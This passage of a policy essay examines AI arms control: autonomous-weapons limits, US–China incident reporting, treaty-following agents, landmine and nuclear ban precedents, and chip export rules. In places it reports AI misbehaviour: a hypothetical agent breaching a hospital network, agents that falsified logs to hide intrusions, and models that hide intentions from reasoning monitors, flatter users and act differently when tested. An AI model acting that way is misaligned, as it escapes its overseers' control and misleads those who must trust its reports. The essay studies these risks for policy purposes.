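Limits on autonomous weapons that target people would constrain the United States and China less than limits on all autonomous weapons, because a war over Taiwan would be fought mainly with ships, aircraft and missiles. They would constrain Russia much more, because it uses drones to hunt individual soldiers in Ukraine. States may abandon such a rule under pressure, as when five European neighbours of Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban. Support for domestic limits is also incomplete in Washington. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but Congress has not passed them, according to Frudd.

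States have shared safety methods with rivals before. In the 1960s American officials publicly described the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. Locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer without making those weapons more powerful. Sharing a method for keeping an AI agent inside a test environment would similarly improve safety without making a rival's AI more powerful. Test results are more sensitive, because a report on how well a model breaks into networks also shows how useful it would be as a weapon. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even so, some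 Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, so they evidently take part of the danger seriously.

These states would have the least reason to keep a training cap, because a government that wanted one because it believed AI was extremely powerful would also be more tempted to cheat in secret. Inspectors could find the largest training runs, but neither government currently wants a cap. Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An accident that frightened both leaders could change this judgement more than any improvement in inspections.

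### An agent in a hospital network

Incident reporting looks like the most promising rule, but the US and Chinese governments would have much to settle even in a simple case. Suppose a Chinese company is testing whether an AI agent can find flaws in software, and someone mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a hospital network in Ohio, and the hospital has to cancel operations. Its staff can trace the intrusion to China but can't tell whether anyone ordered it.

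Australia, a US ally, said that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if an agent entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

The company's engineers would probably know first. They would have to stop the agent and tell a Chinese regulator. The regulator would then have to tell its American counterpart, which would tell the hospital how to lock the agent out. The warning could fail at any of these steps, but domestic law matters most at the first, when the company reports to its regulator. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it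 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be far too long for a foreign government deciding whether it is under attack.

It may also be unclear which country should report. An American company could run a Chinese model on servers in Singapore. In October researchers detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent said its review had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. The simplest rule would require the operator's government to report, whoever built the model, because the operator can usually stop the agent.

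The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo's was unauthorised access, which would cover the break-in even if no patient suffered. Chan expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. A channel could use all three thresholds with different deadlines, and those below are only illustrative.

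| What the agent has done | Who should talk | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a foreign network without disrupting it | Technical staff | Three days |
| Disrupted a hospital, or escaped its operator's control abroad | Officials on duty day and night | One hour |
| Entered a nuclear command system, or disrupted many hospitals at once | The two leaders' offices | Immediately |

An hour is too short to establish what went wrong, so the first message would need to say only that the agent came from a Chinese company, that the government had not ordered an attack, and how the hospital could recognise and block the agent. The explanation could follow in a few weeks. If every failed login triggered a report, officials would soon stop reading them, so the duty to report should start only when an agent has got into a system.

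Both sides would have things to hide. The company might conceal the accident from Beijing to avoid punishment. Beijing might conceal that the agent was working for an intelligence service, or that it had entered other networks too. Beijing could also pass on a false account in good faith if the agent had falsified logs, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did to try to hide their activity. Washington might not want to reveal how it traced the agent, especially if American spies were already inside the company's systems. It might also exaggerate the damage, or keep a copy of the agent's tools for its own use.

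A government could report a deliberate attack as an accident. That might work once, but a series of reported accidents at militarily useful targets would be hard to believe. Victims can check part of any report against their own records, so the channel would not depend entirely on trust. Its larger weakness is that China might refuse to answer during a dispute, as it did after the balloon incident. The two governments could reduce that risk by letting technical staff exchange warnings without waiting for political approval, and by agreeing that sending a warning is not an admission of legal liability.

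### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

It would be better if the agent had refused to enter the hospital at all. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their agents to obey instructions except where an action would breach a particular treaty. Suppose a treaty bans AI agents from entering foreign hospital networks without permission, and an intelligence service asks its agent how badly a new strain of flu is affecting the rival country. The agent would work through several steps:

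1. It checks whether the treaty forbids the task itself. Finding out about flu is allowed.
2. It drafts a plan and notices that one step, logging in to a hospital database with a stolen password, may be a breach.
3. It reads the relevant clause and considers what it could mean, using the normal rules of treaty interpretation or the rulings of a body named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the step is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty permits.
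5. If the risk is too high, it refuses the step and looks for a lawful one, such as reading published health statistics.

A government that used such agents could reassure others that its software would not break a treaty on its own initiative. This would have some value, because an agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law has no conscience and is less likely than an official to leak to the press. In experiments the article cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. The agents could also follow a non-binding text as strictly as a treaty, so the two governments could try this approach before taking on any legal duty.

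The article accepts that today's agents are too unreliable for this. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but did not follow it when they answered questions. When developers train a model by penalising bad intentions in its written reasoning, it can learn to leave them out. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might interpret the treaty to suit its own government.

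One answer is for each party to test the other's agents on many cases until both accept the agents' decisions, even if neither fully understands the reasoning behind them. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing would also show a rival how to mislead the agents, for example by disguising a military network as a hospital's, so governments would be reluctant to hand over their most important agents.

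A successful test would apply only to the version tested, so the parties would need to know that the same model was running afterwards with the same instructions. Publishing the instructions would not prove this, and checking it would require access to the computers. A state could also give forbidden work to an ordinary agent in another department, or deceive the treaty-following agent by telling it that a real hospital network was a training simulation.

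Treaty-following agents would therefore help an honest government more than they would restrain a dishonest one. They could reduce accidental break-ins, and so the number of incidents that the two governments had to explain to each other. If an agent did break the treaty, the parties might dispute whether its act counted as the state's. The article recommends that it should, and the parties could write this into the treaty so that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

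## Is an agreement without Russia and China worth having?

States that want binding AI rules could write a treaty without any government that refuses to join. Neither Russia, China nor the United States could block it, but it would bind only the states that joined.

### The case against

Suppose the United States and its allies capped their largest training run at 100 units of computing power, while China stayed outside and doubled its largest run every year from 20 units. China would overtake them in about two years and four months, or sooner if researchers and investors moved to countries without a cap. It would have little reason to join later, because it would already benefit from its rivals' restraint. If the danger came from a system that nobody could control, the members would have given up their lead without becoming safer, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could still reach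 their networks.

Similarly, an army that kept a person in charge of every attack might face an army whose drones chose their own targets, faster than a person could and even when jammed. Soldiers on the law-abiding side would die because of the treaty, and their government would probably soon leave it.

Three earlier weapons bans offer some evidence of whether this happens. The United States, Russia and China belong to none of them.

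| Treaty | Parties | What the members gave up | What the outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 162 | More than 55 million mines | Several stopped making or exporting mines; Russia has used them widely in Ukraine |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | More than 100 | About 1.5 million weapons | Russia and Ukraine used them; the United States supplied Ukraine |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 75 | No warheads, because they had none | Kept more than 12,000 warheads |

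### What the landmine ban achieved

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, but allows mines designed to destroy vehicles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 157 of the 162 members report having no stockpile, and 32 have cleared all known minefields on their territory.

The ban also influenced some countries that never joined. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines had almost stopped by the late 1990s. The United States had banned exports in 1992, and *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) lists it with Egypt, Israel and Nepal among the non-members that have stopped production. The campaign still lists China as a producer because Beijing has not promised to stop permanently, but the campaign has no evidence that China is making mines now.

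Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013, partly because several wars ended in those years. By 2025 they had risen to 6,929, a count that includes victims of other unexploded weapons. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign's first report in 1999. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half as refugees returned to contaminated land, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

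Restraint by countries outside the treaty proved fragile. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to the 1992 export ban and its own 2022 policy. The Trump administration then reversed earlier limits on American mine use. US forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, according to the campaign's latest report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

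### The members that left

Ukraine is the clearest case of a Mine Ban Treaty member fighting a non-member that uses the banned weapon. Russia has laid antipersonnel mines there on a large scale since 2022, and Ukraine has responded by making its own, including 3D-printed ones that it drops from drones. In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, arguing that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty forbids these mines "under any circumstances" and does not allow a party to leave during a war.

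Five countries near Russia gave notice that summer that they would leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

These withdrawals are weaker evidence for the objection than they seem. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that other modern weapons were more effective, that mines did little against armoured units, and that minefields needed guarding day and night. In December 2024 the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee that his country did not need to leave the treaty. Three months later both governments recommended leaving, saying that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated". The commanders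 may have changed their minds, or ministers may have wanted to show resolve.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lose the same members first, and their earlier votes would give little warning. All five countries had voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the mine ban before leaving it.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. The members of the 2008 convention banning these weapons finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Even in the United States, which has not joined, the last manufacturer stopped production in 2016, saying it had become hard to get political approval for exports.

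But the ban did not stop countries outside it from using the cluster munitions they already had. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them since 2022, and the United States began supplying Ukraine from its own stocks in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. MAG (2026), a demining charity, lists nine countries where new use in 2025–26 is thought to have left more unexploded bombs. Thailand, which is also outside the convention, has admitted using cluster munitions, according to ICBL-CMC, the umbrella body for the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

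The nuclear ban treaty has had less effect. It took effect in January 2021 and forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Membership is growing slowly, from 69 states in November 2023 to 75. The world's nuclear arsenal is expected to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

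The conference did agree on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The conference also called for people to keep control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, linked the conference to a new British inquiry into nuclear-test veterans and a wider French compensation law, but the timing alone does not prove a connection.

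In all three cases the outsiders kept the weapons they wanted. It is less clear that the members suffered for their restraint. Members of the mine ban had substitutes, including antivehicle mines and artillery, and members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. A country that stopped training frontier models might have no substitute, so the objection is stronger against a training cap than against these bans.

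### Influence without membership

Campaigners turned people against landmines by showing them children who had lost legs. The same stigma would be harder to create around autonomous weapons, because a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wounds as one with a pilot. A ban on machines that hunt people would be easier to explain than a rule about how much control an operator needs. A training run has no visible victims unless something later goes badly wrong.

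States can also agree on common standards without banning anything. The US-led 2023 declaration on military AI calls on armed forces to test their systems throughout their use, train operators, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The declaration has no inspectors, but standards are useful among allies because one ally's badly tested drones could hit another's troops.

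The declaration also lost its most specific promise. The version that the United States published in February 2023 said states should keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out. So a text can become weaker without Russia or China taking part. Marijan wrote in C4ISRNET that neither the United States nor its allies were very interested in binding law on military AI.

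Members with large markets could require foreign companies to follow their rules to sell there. The European Union already does this for very large AI models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks wherever they are based. A Chinese laboratory that wants European customers therefore has a reason to comply. Such requirements give members no leverage over the Chinese army or companies that sell only at home.

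Countries that stay out of an agreement sometimes join later. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, then joined in 2020, a year after Trump had renounced the American signature. The treaty lets each party judge its own arms exports, so China gave up little by joining and looked more cooperative than the United States. China and France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and the treaty let both keep their nuclear weapons. Countries joining a cap on AI training would have to give up much more.

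Members can protect themselves while they wait for Russia and China to join. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, with the limit rising to 16 if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. An AI treaty could raise its training cap once an outsider exceeded it, so members would not have to choose between falling behind and leaving. They would need good intelligence about the outsider's training runs, and a false alarm could restart the race.

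### Chips as leverage

A few countries can restrict an outsider's computing power without its consent. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and the United States has Nvidia. South Korea makes much of the specialised memory, Germany supplies the optics for ASML's machines, and Japan supplies other essential tools and chemicals. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2023, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. But no treaty obliges these governments to act together, and each has companies that want Chinese customers.

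For years Chinese companies could rent abroad the advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

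The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 tries to close this gap. Its main requirements are:

- Rented computing: a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Russia or 20 other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.
- Chips already abroad: data centres that provide such access now must obtain a licence within 90 days. Chips installed for another purpose also fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
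- Middlemen: the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
- Smuggling routes: shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, except those to American companies that report on them.

The rule does not ban these exports outright. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will review applications case by case.

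The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them, which is close to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. 750 such chips would take about five months to do the same work. The rule would therefore slow a run of that size but not prevent it, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years.

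The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to say that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority. The department's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the law firm took as a sign of disagreement within the government.

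### Can China do without them?

China's own chips don't yet weaken the controls much, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. Washington is also trying to keep Huawei out of foreign markets. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Open models are harder to control. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so Russia could adapt one for military planning without training a frontier model itself. Running a model for millions of people still takes many chips, but a small group misusing one needs far fewer. Published models would remain available even if chip controls delayed the next Chinese one.

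Slowing China down could still make a partial training cap workable for a time. In the earlier example, China passed the members in a little over two years because its largest run doubled annually. If chip controls cut that growth to 30% a year, China would need about six years. The members could use the extra time to negotiate or to make their own systems safer.

Pressure on chips could push Beijing to negotiate, or it could persuade China to become independent of foreign chips. So far it seems to have done some of both. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the November rule came out. But Bessent said in The Straits Times that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy, which suggests that Beijing would accept slower progress now for a secure supply later.

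The United States has not seriously tested whether China would accept limits on AI in exchange for chips. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China a weaker chip, the H20, as part of a bargain over rare earths, which used some of its leverage to get magnets instead of AI limits. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, showing that China could refuse the chips.

A coalition could instead offer large shipments of chips to data centres that accepted inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar rule: most countries can buy a reactor only if they open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The offer would become less attractive each year as Chinese chips improved, so the coalition would do better to make it soon. The offer would do little about autonomous weapons, which don't need advanced chips.

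### After Geneva

The Geneva conference in November kept talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW until 2028 but did not settle whether they would lead to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend a protocol. But the Red Cross urged states to "find a way to deliver" the negotiations that 163 of them had called for in October. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that some observers and former military officers said governments should prepare for a process outside the CCW.

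| Route | How states would adopt a treaty | Earlier example | Position of the major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the CCW | Consensus | Laser weapons, 1995 | Take part, and each can block |
| A conference hosted by willing states | Two-thirds majority if they can't agree | Landmines, 1997 | Could stay away but not block |
| A conference called by the General Assembly | Two-thirds majority if they can't agree | Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Could attend but not block |

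The landmine ban also followed a disappointment in the CCW, whose members agreed in 1996 to restrict mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 did. During the final talks the United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other states refused, and the United States, which could have blocked the ban in the CCW, stayed out.

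A General Assembly process would be open to every UN member, which would make it harder for Russia or China to dismiss the result as a Western project. Opponents could slow the talks, but other members can outvote them. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

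Supporters could pursue both tracks by asking the Assembly now to call a conference for 2028 if the CCW hasn't produced a protocol by then. Russia would have less to gain from delay, though it could also use the Assembly track as an excuse to stop cooperating in the CCW.

### How many states, and how strict?

Whichever route they chose, supporters would have to decide how far to weaken the rules to gain more members. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, and broad declarations such as New Delhi's have attracted both the United States and China by asking for voluntary measures. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations ask for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Fewer states would ratify it, but those that did would have to change which weapons their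 armies buy.

For weapons, a strict agreement without Russia and China seems better than a weak one that includes them. Countries outside it could join later, while a weak agreement could give governments an excuse to say that the problem was solved. A ban limited to weapons that target people would also let members near Russia use autonomous systems against tanks and incoming missiles, so they would have less reason to withdraw. For incident reporting, however, an undemanding rule that includes China would be more useful than a strict one without it, because the two sides need to be able to reach each other in a crisis.

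A training cap could work with very few members if they were the right ones. The United States and China could cover nearly all frontier training between them. Great powers have made this kind of agreement before. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then invited all other countries to join. France and China refused and carried out roughly 60 more tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. The treaty was still clearly worth having, because the three founders, which had carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests, stopped them completely, and radioactive fallout declined.

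The founders of the test ban were causing most of the harm it addressed. A US–China agreement on frontier models would have the same advantage, at least until other countries could train them too. An agreement on autonomous weapons would not, because Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and Iran also make or use advanced military drones. The two powers would probably write exceptions for themselves. Countries left out of the negotiations would have to accept those exceptions, and might refuse to help enforce the rest of the agreement.
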